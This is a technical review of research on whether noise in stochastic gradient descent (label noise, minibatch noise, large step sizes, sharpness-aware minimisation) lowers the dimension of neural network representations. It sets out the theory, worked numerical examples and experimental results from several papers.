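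Noise with an average of zero can still move the weights in a consistent direction. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains this by separating fast movement across the set of zero-loss solutions from slow movement along it. The zero-loss solutions are like the level floor of a valley whose walls are steeper at one end. At distance z from the floor, the loss is a(s)z²/2, where s is the position along the valley and a(s) is the steepness of the walls, so the slope of the loss along the valley is a′(s)z²/2. Since z is squared, noise in either direction across the valley pushes the weights towards the end with shallower walls.

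The average of z² is proportional to η, and each update multiplies the slope by another η, so the drift per update is of order η². With a learning rate ten times smaller, the drift therefore needs 100 times as many updates to cover the same distance. Li and colleagues prove that their description holds for about η⁻² updates, which is long enough for the drift to matter, and that it extends to noise with any covariance.

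Blanc and colleagues tested the effect by training a model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank five from 2,500 random measurements. The model started from the identity matrix, which has full rank. SGD quickly fitted the measurements with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed large without the noise but fell to zero with it, though much later than the fit, on a timescale proportional to 1/η².

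### What happens when the network fits its data

Damian and colleagues point out that, without label noise, minibatch SGD that starts at an exact fit stays there, even if the solution is poor. Any irrelevant activity in the representation therefore remains.

The noise can also fade too quickly to have the same effect as the network approaches a fit. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) analyse networks that multiply each input coordinate by its own combination of trained weights and add up the results. They approximate SGD by a random process whose noise scales with the error. When the network can represent the target exactly, they prove that, for small enough step sizes and with high probability, the average loss in this process falls to zero exponentially fast, and the noise fades with it.

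This limits the total compression. In the example with the irrelevant unit, suppose the squared error starts at 1 and halves every 1,000 updates. The squared errors then sum to about 1,440 over all of training. With η = 0.01 and σₓ² = 1, the unit loses only about 7% of its activity, however long training continues. If the squared error stayed at 1, the unit's activity would halve every 14,000 updates.

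On some tasks, training cannot remove all of the error. A linear network with one Gaussian input cannot output exactly 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, and its best fit has an average squared error of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. Blanc and colleagues note that label noise of fixed size δ is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, with targets y + δ and y − δ. Minibatch noise alone can therefore act like label noise when the data cannot be fit exactly. They suggest that large and complex datasets might have a similar effect if the updates stay large for long enough, but they do not prove it.

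### Noise of a different shape selects a different solution

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, compared label noise with Gaussian noise of equal size in all directions. Their model has the output

v₁²x₁ + v₂²x₂ + … + v_d²x_d

The model is equivalent to a two-layer network in which hidden unit i has activity vᵢxᵢ and readout weight vᵢ. If the inputs vary independently, the rank of the hidden representation equals the number of nonzero weights. The true solution has only a few nonzero weights. Training uses far fewer examples than weights and starts with every weight at the same large value.

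HaoChen and colleagues prove that SGD with strong enough label noise and a suitable learning-rate schedule recovers the true solution with probability at least 0.9. Gradient descent without noise, starting from large weights, fits the examples with a dense solution. Adding Gaussian noise does not fix this. Even when all the true weights are zero, the continuous-time version of gradient descent with Gaussian noise does not settle into any stable distribution if there are at most a third as many examples as weights.

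The difference comes from how the noise depends on the weights. Label noise changes each vᵢ by an amount proportional to vᵢ. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves a weight at 99% of its original value, so repeated changes shrink it unless the loss gradient counteracts them. A weight at zero stays there. Gaussian noise changes every weight by the same typical amount, whatever the weight's size, so a rise of 0.1 and a fall of 0.1 cancel, and a weight at zero soon moves away.

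Li and colleagues later showed that, in a closely related model with κ nonzero weights out of d, the number of examples label-noise SGD needs is proportional to κ ln d. For gradient descent from large initial weights, the number is proportional to d.

This result is compatible with the injected-noise penalty, because the Gaussian noise that HaoChen and colleagues add accumulates in the weights from one update to the next, whereas the 2019 derivation averages the loss over fresh perturbations of the same weights. But the result shows that training with noise of the wrong shape can miss a low-dimensional solution that training with label noise finds.

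HaoChen and colleagues also trained VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of weights, on photographs in 100 classes. Adding label noise to large-batch training improved validation performance by about 15%, enough to match small-batch training. Gaussian noise improved it by only about 2%, even after they tuned its variance. They did not measure the dimension of the representations.

### The entropic loss

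A general formula for the penalty from minibatch noise comes from comparing SGD with an imaginary form of training in infinitely small steps. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one minibatch and H its Hessian. If the weights follow the gradient continuously for a time η, they change by

−ηg + (η²/2)Hg

plus smaller terms. A real SGD step changes them by −ηg only. To make the continuous path match the real step, one can add (η/4)‖g‖² to the loss, because the gradient of this term is (η/2)Hg, which cancels the difference.

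For example, with a loss of θ²/2 and η = 0.2, a gradient step multiplies θ by 0.8. The continuous path multiplies it by 0.819, and the corrected path by 0.803.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, average this correction over minibatches and call the result the entropic loss:

entropic loss = training loss + (η/4) × average of ‖minibatch gradient‖²

One form of the effective loss covers both finite steps and minibatch noise. It adds a penalty of η/4 times the average squared norm of the minibatch gradients. This average is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared gradient norm of the full training loss, which full-batch gradient descent also penalizes. The second comes from the minibatches and is the variance of the examples' gradients divided by the batch size B. At a minimum of the training loss, the full gradient is zero and only the second part remains. The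 readout's gradient on one example is eh, where e is the output error and h is the hidden representation, so the readout contributes η/(4B) times the average of e²‖h‖² to the penalty at the minimum.

| Kind of noise | Average penalty on one example's hidden vector, for a loss of e²/2 | Once the network fits every original target |
|---|---|---|
| Injected noise in the readout, variance σ² | σ²‖h‖²/2 | continues |
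| Minibatch noise | (η/4B) e²‖h‖² | disappears |
| Label noise, variance s² | (ηs²/4B) ‖h‖² | continues |

Minibatch noise thus weights the squared activity of each example by its squared error. If two examples have the same hidden vector, one with an error of 0.5 counts 2,500 times as much as one with an error of 0.01. The penalty acts mainly on examples that the network gets wrong, although changing the input weights also affects the others.

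For networks with ReLU or linear units, Ziyin and colleagues prove that every layer has the same average squared gradient at a minimum of the entropic loss. They also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and lowered the learning rate after 100 passes through the data. The squared gradient rose, as one would expect if the lower learning rate weakened a penalty on it. Lowering the learning rate again after 150 passes had little effect.

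The entropic loss does not always favour flat minima. Suppose a two-layer linear network has to copy two uncorrelated inputs of equal variance to two outputs. If the labels for both outputs are equally noisy, the minimum of the entropic loss is also the flattest solution. But if the noise variance of one output is 10,000 times that of the other, a formula from Ziyin and colleagues puts the sharpness of that minimum at about 18 times the lowest possible value.

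In linear networks whose only errors are label noise independent of the inputs, removing activity along any irrelevant direction still lowers the entropic loss, because that activity makes the readout's gradients larger without improving the output. This effect does not determine how the variance is spread over the directions needed for the task.

### Learning to copy the input

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied a task in which no direction is irrelevant. The network has to copy its input, and fresh noise in the targets keeps the error from vanishing. It has two linear layers with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output:

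h = (I + W₁)x,  ŷ = (I + W₂)h

Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task, because the residual connections then carry the input through unchanged. Any invertible first layer I + W₁ also works if the second layer inverts it. With 16 inputs, every such solution has a hidden representation of rank 16, so SGD cannot lower the rank without failing the task.

With one input, the two layers multiply by a and 1/a. Arditi and colleagues use a loss of e², for which the average squared gradient is 4(a² + 1/a²) when the input and the noise have variance 1. This average is 17 at a = 2 and is smallest, at 8, when a = 1 or a = −1. In their simulations, SGD quickly reached a pair of weights that copied the input, then drifted slowly to one of these two solutions.

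With more inputs and equally noisy targets, the entropic loss predicts that the first layer is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The networks learned layers close to this form. If the targets have noise variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, with an average of 1, the singular values of the first layer should be their fourth roots, and those of the second layer should be the inverses of those roots. Arditi and colleagues tested this prediction at nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, with noise variances that spanned a factor of 100. They compared the matrix (I + W₁)ᵀ(I + W₁), whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the first layer, with its predicted value. The average relative errors were between 0.005 and 0.048, whereas the zero-weight solution would have had an error of 0.585.

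The fourth-root law implies that unequal noise can lower the participation ratio without removing any direction. Suppose two inputs have equal variance, but one target has 16 times the noise variance of the other. The first layer then stretches one input twice as much as the other, so the hidden variances are in the ratio 4 to 1. The participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.47, although the rank is still 2 and the network still copies both inputs.

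As the noise in one target approaches zero, the participation ratio approaches 1. When that noise is exactly zero, the entropic loss has no minimum among the networks that copy the input, because it keeps falling as the first layer shrinks one direction toward zero and the second layer grows without limit to restore it. A representation with a low participation ratio may therefore still contain a small dimension that the task needs.

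In deeper networks, the first and last layers absorb the differences in noise, and each layer between them stretches all directions equally, so the variances have the same proportions in every hidden representation. Arditi and colleagues confirmed the predicted pattern of weights in networks of three, four and five layers.

The predictions are less accurate when the inputs have unequal variances and their principal axes do not line up with those of the label noise. In two-dimensional tests with the axes 45 degrees apart, lowering the learning rate did not remove the discrepancies, and they grew as the variances became more unequal. Arditi and colleagues have not proved that SGD converges to the minimum of the entropic loss, and they do not know in general when this loss predicts the outcome.

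They also replaced each weight matrix W with a product AB of two trained matrices of the same size. The network can still compute exactly the same functions, but the gradient for A contains B as a factor, and the gradient for B contains A. If both matrices are zero, all their gradients are zero, even though the targets are noisy. The zero-weight solution is therefore the only minimum of the entropic penalty among the networks that copy the input.

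In simulations without weight decay, the products AB collapsed towards zero, while directly trained matrices stayed far from zero. The same happened when Arditi and colleagues added ReLU units to the layers. With equally noisy targets, the sum of the layers' contributions, each measured relative to the size of the input, ended at 0.003 in the factored network and 0.87 in the directly trained one. Both networks copied the input to within 1%.

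This collapse of the weights does not compress the representation. When W₁ is zero, the hidden vector equals the input, so it keeps all of the input's dimensions and their variances. In the example with two unequally noisy targets, the entropic loss predicts a participation ratio of 2 for the factored network and 1.47 for the direct one, even though both networks have the same task and noise and can represent the same functions.

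## Do simulated networks lose more dimensions when their updates are noisier?

The theory predicts that noisier updates remove more task-irrelevant activity, although minibatch noise may act slowly and fade as a network fits its data. Researchers can test the prediction in simulations by training the same network with different amounts of noise and comparing the resulting representations.

### Injected noise in an image classifier

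Recanatesi and colleagues tested their prediction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their network had seven fully connected layers of 200 ReLU units, and they trained it with SGD on squared error. The input weights started at random values, and every later weight matrix started as the identity, which copies its input. In one version of training, they also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights of every layer.

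This noise is larger than it may seem, because each unit sums the disturbances from 200 incoming weights. If the activity entering a layer has length 1, the noise adds a random vector of length about 0.005 × √200, or 0.07, before the ReLU.

The dimension fell more through the layers of the network trained with injected noise, as the theory predicts. Recanatesi and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of each class separately, so the result covers variation among pictures of the same kind of clothing but not the directions that separate the classes.

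Testing whether minibatch noise has the same effect requires comparing batch sizes. Recanatesi and colleagues state that smaller batches also led to stronger compression, but they do not show the data. Without the details of the runs, we cannot tell whether the noise or the larger number of updates per pass through the data caused the difference.

### Batch size 1 against the full batch

Farrell published a comparison that avoids this problem. The inputs came from 60 tight clusters scattered at random in a high-dimensional space. A random half of the clusters had one label, and the rest had the other. A flat boundary can already separate these inputs, so the network does not need to expand them, and one dimension is enough to tell the two labels apart. The representation also has many dimensions to lose. For example, 60 randomly placed cluster centres in a 200-dimensional space have a participation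 ratio of about 46.

Farrell trained ten-layer feedforward networks on this task, using either one example or the full training set for each update, and tracked the participation ratio of the last hidden layer. Each weight matrix started as the identity. Some networks used squared error and others used cross-entropy, which converts the outputs into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The hidden units were linear, ReLU or tanh, a function that maps every number to between −1 and 1. Farrell also ran the comparison on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves.

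| Network | Hidden units | Loss | Low dimension at batch size 1? | Low dimension at full batch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | linear | squared error | yes | no |
| Feedforward | ReLU | squared error | yes | no |
| Feedforward | ReLU | cross-entropy | yes | no |
| Feedforward | tanh | cross-entropy | yes | yes |
| Recurrent | linear | squared error | yes | no |
| Recurrent | tanh | squared error | yes | much less compression |
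| Recurrent | tanh | cross-entropy | yes | yes |

Farrell compared the feedforward networks after equal numbers of updates, so the small-batch networks didn't have more updates in which to lose dimensions. The full-batch networks kept more dimensions even though their training loss was lower throughout, so incomplete learning can't explain the difference.

The "full-batch" updates may still have contained some noise. In the recurrent tests, the full batch was 200 samples, and Farrell describes the simulations in general as giving the network new samples throughout training. If that applied here too, the noise in full-batch updates had about 1/200 of the variance at batch size 1, so the comparison would still be between high and low noise.

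With tanh units and cross-entropy, the full-batch networks also compressed, so compression does not always require minibatch noise. Farrell suggests that saturation may be the reason. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the outputs for the correct classes grow, which encourages large weights, and large weights push tanh units towards −1 or 1. For example, inputs of 1 and 2 to a tanh unit give activities of 0.76 and 0.96. If the weights triple, the inputs become 3 and 6, and the activities differ by only 0.005. Saturation can therefore bring different examples of a class to almost the same point without any noise.

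### Compression depended on the optimiser

The other exception affects the whole table, because the theory is about plain SGD and Farrell trained these networks with RMSprop, a variant of it. Farrell found similar results with Adam, a related method, but reports no significant compression with plain SGD. The thesis does not show the plain SGD runs.

RMSprop keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides each update by the square root of that average. Adam does the same and also averages recent gradients. This division changes the noise in two ways that could make compression stronger.

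First, the noise no longer shrinks as the error shrinks. If the minibatch gradients for a weight alternate between g and −g, RMSprop divides them by g and moves the weight by about η each time, however small the error is.

Second, the noise becomes more equal across weights. If an example has hidden vector (2, 0.1) and error 0.5, plain SGD changes the two readout weights by −η and −0.05η. If these gradients are typical in size for each weight, RMSprop changes both weights by about −η. The noise is then more like the injected noise of the 2019 model, although the changes to different weights are still correlated.

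RMSprop also invalidates a step in Farrell's derivation, which relies on gradient steps moving the hidden vector only along the readout. With a readout of (1, 0.1), the gradients for the second unit's input weights are a tenth as large as those for the first unit's. RMSprop scales them up to match, so the hidden vector moves roughly along (1, 1), and much of that movement doesn't affect the output. So even at full batch, a network trained with RMSprop can gain or lose irrelevant activity for reasons outside the theory.

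Under RMSprop, the batch size affects the size of the average update as well as the noise. Suppose the average gradient for some weight is 0.1 and the gradients of single examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. At batch size 1, RMSprop divides the gradient by about 1, so the average update is 0.1η, where η is the learning rate. At full batch it divides by 0.1, so the update is η. The full-batch network therefore takes steps ten times as large along the average gradient. Farrell used the same learning rate for both batch sizes in the recurrent tests, so those comparisons changed the effective speed of training along with the noise.

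The theory predicts only slow compression under plain SGD, so the absence of compression in Farrell's plain SGD runs doesn't refute it. The runs may have been too short, or the error may have vanished too soon. But such a slow effect doesn't explain well the compression that did occur. The experiments show that batch size can affect dimension when the optimiser rescales the gradients, but not whether the theory's mechanism is responsible.

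It is also unclear how the 2019 noise-injection experiment bears on this question, because the paper describes the training method as SGD, a name Farrell's thesis also uses for RMSprop and Adam.

### Recurrent networks can expand without compressing

Farrell's thesis also contains an early account of the recurrent-network experiments that Farrell and colleagues later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They kept the training method fixed and varied the inputs and the network's starting weights. The network had 200 tanh units, with activity

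hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + xₜ + b)

The input xₜ appeared for one step. The network then ran for nine steps without input, and a linear readout classified its activity at step 10. The network applies the same weights W at every step, so each step acts like a layer in a feedforward network.

The starting W was 0.99 times the identity plus a matrix of random numbers. When these numbers had a standard deviation of about 0.014, the network began at the "edge of chaos", where small differences between two states grow only slightly over time. With a standard deviation of about 0.18, it was strongly chaotic, and small differences grew quickly.

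The inputs were again 60 clusters, each randomly assigned one of two labels. In one version the inputs filled all 200 dimensions. In another they lay on a plane, with the two classes too mixed for a straight line to separate. Farrell delivered the two-dimensional inputs either to all the units or to only two of them. All networks in the table below used RMSprop and a batch size of 10.

| Inputs | Edge-of-chaos start | Strongly chaotic start |
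|---|---|---|
| 200-dimensional | strong compression, perfect accuracy | strong compression, perfect accuracy |
| Two-dimensional, to all units | slight expansion, lower accuracy | expansion to step 7, then compression; nearly perfect accuracy |
| Two-dimensional, to two units | little expansion, about 75% accuracy | expansion with no clear compression; nearly perfect accuracy |

With 200-dimensional inputs, training lowered the dimension whether the networks started at the edge of chaos or strongly chaotic. The edge-of-chaos networks settled into stable states that preserved the answer after step 10. In the strongly chaotic networks, the classes began to mix again after that step, when the loss no longer depended on the activity. These networks learned a new set of clusters and labels faster.

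Before training, the strongly chaotic networks expanded the representation of two-dimensional inputs enough for a linear readout to separate the classes. Training added the compression between steps 7 and 10 when all the units received the input, but raised the dimension further when only two did.

This last case is consistent with the idea that a network balances expansion and compression, but it is a problem for the claim that the task sets the final dimension. The two-dimensional tasks have the same arrangement of clusters and labels, apart from an overall scale. They differ in which units receive the input, but only one of them led to compression. Farrell notes that the dimension in the other case was still small compared with the 200 units, and that linear readouts of those representations generalised less reliably.

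The starting weights influenced the result at least as clearly as the task did. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Robust Representations by Dynamically Balancing Compression and Expansion*, an earlier version of the same work, also concludes that the initial dynamics affect whether networks learn to raise or lower dimension. The loss function mattered too. The edge-of-chaos networks in the table were trained with cross-entropy, but Farrell mentions that they did learn to expand two-dimensional inputs when trained with squared error.

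Changing the learning rate had the effect expected from noise. With two-dimensional inputs to all units, doubling the rate strongly reduced the expansion in the chaotic network, and halving it made the later compression much weaker. But a higher learning rate also moves the weights further from their starting values in the same number of updates. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* suggests that this larger movement could matter by itself. Its theory includes a parameter that controls how strongly a recurrent network learns features, and the theory predicts the suppression of chaos and a transition to low-dimensional dynamics.

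### Large steps can keep minibatch noise alive

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that plain SGD can keep its noise without an adaptive optimiser. If the learning rate is large enough, the weights jump back and forth across a valley of the loss and never settle at the bottom, so the errors and the minibatch noise remain.

A model with one weight θ, output θ²x and target x shows the jumping. The best weight is θ = 1. If every input equals 1 and the learning rate is 1.1, each update changes θ to

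θ + 1.1 θ(1 − θ²)

If the weight θ starts at 0.5, for example, it ends up alternating between about 0.815 and 1.116. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the same kind of jumping continues indefinitely when the inputs vary randomly within a limited range.

They then connect this to label noise through an exact identity. With n training examples, an SGD step on one example equals a full-batch step after changing the labels so that this example's error is n times as large and the other errors are zero. These label changes average to zero, and their variance is proportional to the loss. If large steps hold the loss roughly constant, SGD should therefore behave like full-batch gradient descent with label noise of constant strength, which favours simpler solutions.

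Andriushchenko and colleagues first tested this on a linear network in which hidden unit i has activity vᵢxᵢ and readout weight uᵢ. The network had 200 inputs, only 20 of which affected the target, and was trained on 80 examples. One run used small steps throughout. The others used large steps for the first 10%, 30% or 50% of training and then lowered the learning rate. The longer the large steps lasted, the fewer inputs the final network used and the better it predicted new examples.

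They also measured the rank of the Jacobian, a matrix in which each row holds the output's gradients with respect to every weight for one example. In this model, the gradients for uᵢ and vᵢ are both multiples of xᵢ, so with enough examples, the rank equals the number of units with at least one nonzero weight. The hidden representation can't have a higher rank than this. The Jacobian's rank fell during the large-step phase, so plain SGD led to a low-dimensional representation in this case.

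Neither large steps nor noise was enough alone. SGD with small steps did not find the sparse solution, and full-batch gradient descent with large steps generally did not find the sparsest one. The model is very simple, but these experiments are better evidence of a role for minibatch noise than the RMSprop experiments because they include a full-batch control.

Compression can harm accuracy, contrary to the 2019 conclusion. In a one-dimensional regression problem with 12 training points and 100 ReLU units, a long phase of large steps produced a simple curve with few bends, but even larger steps left the network unable to fit all the points.

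Andriushchenko and colleagues trained DenseNet-100, an image classification network with about 100 layers, without weight decay. The Jacobian was too large to analyse, so they measured the share of activations that were nonzero and distinct, counting units with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. In the last block of layers, this share was typically 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. The researchers leave open whether the sparser features cause the lower error.

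Sparse features can be high-dimensional. If each of ten inputs activates a different unit, only 10% of the activations are nonzero, but the participation ratio is 9. Ten units that respond to different mixtures of two variables can all be active and distinct while spanning only two dimensions. The DenseNet experiments also kept the batch size at 256 and changed only the learning rate, so they don't separate the effect of noise from that of large steps.

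### An explicit penalty on activity

Another way to test the 2019 argument is to add its penalty on hidden activity directly to the loss. Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, a study of how brains handle irrelevant information. They trained recurrent networks of 50 ReLU units with a loss that included λ/2 times the sum of all squared activities over time. This term is the Tr(C) penalty with an adjustable strength λ, and they interpret it as the energy neurons use to fire.

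Each network first received a colour and then also a shape, which was either thick or thin. The correct answer depended on the combination of colour and shape, not on the width. Stroud and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 25 combinations of λ and noise, and tested whether a linear classifier could recover the width from the networks' activity.

The width was easy to recover only when both the penalty and the noise were weak. With little noise and a strong penalty, the networks largely suppressed the width while still representing the colour. This supports the claim that a penalty on activity removes irrelevant information, although the classifier could always recover the width slightly better than chance. Nearly all the networks solved the task well, except when the penalty and the noise were both strong.

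Stroud and colleagues added noise to the activity instead of the weights, so it is not a good model of SGD's noise. With readout w, activity noise of variance σ² adds an average squared error of σ²‖w‖² to the output, however large the hidden vector is. The network can reduce this error by making its activity ten times larger and its readout ten times smaller. Noise in the readout weights instead favours small activity. As expected with activity noise, their theory predicts that relevant activity first grows as the noise increases, and falls only when the energy cost becomes too high. It also predicts that the strength of irrelevant activity depends mostly on λ, and their simulations showed the same.

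The researchers measured how strongly the networks represented each feature, which does not determine the dimension. A network can also keep information while its units are silent. In small networks with moderate noise and a moderate penalty on activity, the colour drove the inputs to the ReLUs below zero before the shape appeared, when the colour was not yet useful. This silenced the units, so the penalty was zero and a classifier could not recover the colour from their activity. The colour still affected the units' inputs, and the network used it once the shape arrived. Measuring dimension after the ReLU would miss this information, but measuring it before the ReLU could detect it.

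The initial weights also mattered here. When Stroud and colleagues started the input weights at zero, the width stayed nearly undetectable throughout training. When they started them at large random values, the width was still easy to recover after training, even though the task never required it.

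## Do flat minima have low-dimensional representations?

There is also an indirect argument for the hypothesis. Some kinds of noise lead SGD towards flat minima, and a network at a flat minimum may have a compressed representation. The second step relies on an inequality that Ma and Ying (2021) derived in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*.

### Sensitivity to the weights limits sensitivity to the input

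The first layer multiplies the input x by the weights W₁, so a change in the input can have the same effect as a change in the weights. Take a network with one output f, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to W₁x, the numbers that enter the first hidden layer. Raising the weight from input j to unit i by a small amount ε changes f by εgᵢxⱼ. Over all the first-layer weights, the squares of these sensitivities add up to ‖g‖²‖x‖². Changing the input by a small vector δ instead changes f by g·W₁δ. If m is the largest factor by which W₁ can stretch a vector, the gradient of f with respect to the input has a length of at most m‖g‖. Therefore

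‖input gradient‖ ≤ (m/‖x‖) × ‖first-layer weight gradient‖

For example, if x has length 5, m is 2 and the weight gradient has length 10, then g has length 2 and the input gradient has length at most 4.

For a network that fits its data exactly under a loss of e²/2, the sharpness is the average squared gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. The first-layer weights are some of these, so

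average ‖input gradient‖² ≤ (m²/smallest ‖x‖²) × sharpness

At a flat minimum, small changes to a training input therefore have little effect on the output, as long as m is not too large. In a fully connected network that Ma and Ying trained on Fashion-MNIST, m rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 updates, with nearly all of the rise in the first 20,000. The factor m² grew almost fivefold, so the sharpness would have had to fall by the same factor to keep the bound at its starting value.

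Ma and Ying also worked out which exact fits are stable under SGD with learning rate η and batch size B. If small displacements of the weights do not grow on average, the average squared gradient for each weight is at most 2/η. If the mean square of the displacements does not grow either, the average fourth power of the gradient is at most 4B/η². The second limit matters when a few examples have much larger gradients than the rest. Suppose η is 0.1 and only one of 1,000 examples has a nonzero gradient for some weight. The first limit caps that example's squared gradient at 20,000, while the second caps it at about 2,800 for a batch size of 20 and about 630 for a batch size of 1.

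Ma and Ying found a strong correlation between the sizes of the weight and input gradients in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Higher learning rates and smaller batches tended to make both gradients smaller.

### Three local measures

Chen and colleagues, two of whom were also authors of the 2019 paper, extended the inequality to networks with several outputs. They consider a tiny ball of inputs around a training example, which the network turns into an ellipsoid of outputs. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the factors by which the network stretches the ball along the ellipsoid's axes. With N outputs, there are N of these factors, and they define three measures:

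- The local volumetric ratio is the product s₁s₂…s_N, which compares the volume of the ellipsoid with that of an N-dimensional ball of the original radius.
- The maximum local sensitivity is the largest of the factors.
- The local dimensionality is the participation ratio of their squares, (s₁² + s₂² + …)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …).

Chen and colleagues average each measure over the training examples. The inequality limits the sum s₁² + s₂² + …, which is the squared size of all the input gradients together. No single factor can exceed the square root of this sum, and a slightly tighter version of the argument gives

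average maximum local sensitivity ≤ m × √(average of 1/‖x‖²) × √sharpness

The bound on volume follows from the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The volumetric ratio at one example is therefore at most (sum of squares/N)^(N/2). The bound on the average volume is much weaker, because a single example could account for nearly all of the sharpness. If all n inputs have the same length, this bound contains the factor n^((N−1)/2), which is 10¹⁸ for 10,000 examples and ten outputs.

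The local dimensionality has no such bound, because the sharpness limits the sum of the squares and the dimension depends only on their ratios. Two outputs are enough to show the difference:

| Stretch factors | Sum of squares | Volumetric ratio | Maximum sensitivity | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.47 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.47 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 |
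| (2, 0.1) | 4.01 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The third row has the smallest sum of squares but the highest dimension.

This does not contradict the result that the flattest solutions of some linear networks have low rank. Those solutions minimise the sum of the singular values of the whole input–output map, which is a stronger condition than a limit on the sum of their squares. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that this difference can greatly affect how accurately a solution recovers the true map. With 600 random Gaussian measurements of a 60 × 60 map, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared singular values has an expected squared error of five sixths of the true map's squared size. To be accurate, this fit needs a number of measurements proportional to the map's 3,600 entries. If the map has low rank, a number proportional to the rank times 120, the number of rows plus columns, is enough for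 the flattest solution.

### Volume followed sharpness more closely than dimension did

Chen and colleagues trained VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers of weights, on two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They used SGD with a batch size of 20 and tested learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, using five random initialisations for each. Once the training loss was close to zero, sharpness and volume fell together, and higher learning rates led to lower values of both.

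They then kept the learning rate at 0.1 and used batch sizes of 8, 20 and 32. Smaller batches led to flatter minima and smaller volumes. But at a batch size of 32, the sharpness stopped falling after about 50,000 updates while the volume continued to shrink. On test images, the sharpness rose during training, but the volume still fell. So something other than flatness must also have reduced the volume.

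The local dimensionality fell as the training loss approached zero. A task with two classes needs only one direction in the output, so learning the task could have caused this fall even without noise. After the loss neared zero, when the flatness theory should apply, the dimensionality changed in both sets of runs in ways that the sharpness did not explain.

Chen and colleagues also trained 100 networks each of VGG-11, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and a four-layer fully connected network, varying the learning rate, batch size and initial weights. In all three types, sharpness correlated well with volume and maximum sensitivity, but more weakly with local dimensionality.

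In the fully connected networks, the bound correlated negatively even with the sensitivity that it limits. The sharpness includes the effect of weights in every layer, whereas the inequality uses only the first layer's share. When Chen and colleagues added up the output's sensitivity to the inputs of every layer, this sum correlated positively with its own bound in all three types of network.

Chen and colleagues also tested larger networks, comparing 181 pretrained vision transformers and related models, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They measured sharpness by randomly changing each weight in proportion to its size, and adjusted the sensitivity for the size of the input. Flatter models generally had lower sensitivity, though some models from the MobileViT and FastViT families did not fit the trend. Without scaling for weight size and input size, there was no such correlation.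 They did not measure local dimensionality in these models, so the comparison is not evidence about dimension.

These results weaken the indirect argument for the 2019 hypothesis. Noise may lead to flatter minima, and flatter minima may have smaller local volumes, but neither step implies fewer dimensions. Chen and colleagues conclude that mechanisms other than sharpness also affect local dimensionality. This does not refute the original claim, which covers more of the representation than the neighbourhood of one input. For example, suppose the outputs vary only along the first axis near one image and only along the second axis near another. The local dimensionality is 1 at both images, but the two neighbourhoods together span two dimensions.

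### The bounds do not cover task-irrelevant directions

The experiments measured the network's outputs, but the 2019 hypothesis is mainly about hidden representations. Chen and colleagues derive a similar bound for the last hidden layer, but its denominator is the smallest factor by which the readout stretches any direction in that layer. If there are more hidden units than outputs, some directions have no effect on the outputs, so this factor is zero and the bound is infinite. In a network with 200 hidden units and ten outputs, the bound therefore does not limit how strongly the hidden representation responds along task-irrelevant directions.

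The sharpness includes the average of ‖h‖², which is the 2019 penalty, but this term again limits only the total size of the hidden vectors, not how they change with the input.

The bounds also assume squared error and a training loss near zero. Under cross-entropy, a network can become flatter and more sensitive to its input at the same time. In a ReLU network whose single output f gives the correct class a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), each example contributes p(1 − p) times the squared weight gradient of f to the sharpness. Multiplying the readout by 3.14 raises p from 0.9 to 0.999. This makes the squared gradient at most ten times as large but reduces p(1 − p) by a factor of 90, so the sharpness falls at least ninefold even though the output becomes about three times as sensitive to the input.

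### Training for flatness can lower the dimension

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) tests this more directly by making the minima flatter on purpose and measuring the hidden layers. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the minibatch loss fastest, then uses the gradient there to update the original weights. For small ρ, this is equivalent to adding ρ times the length of the minibatch gradient to the loss.

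The researchers counted the principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance in a layer. In an 18-layer image classifier trained on three sets of photographs, this count fell steadily as ρ increased. The effect appeared even with a small learning rate and no weight decay. They also measured publicly available models trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and a related network without attention, Mixer-B/16.

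| Layer | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, SAM | Mixer-B/16, standard | Mixer-B/16, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After half the blocks | 412 | 346 | 425 | 369 |
| After three quarters | 467 | 426 | 301 | 477 |
| Last | 680 | 617 | 695 | 620 |

The count was lower with SAM in every comparison except the Mixer after three quarters of its blocks. This is better evidence than the local measurements for a link between flatness and dimension, because it covers hidden layers and many inputs at once.

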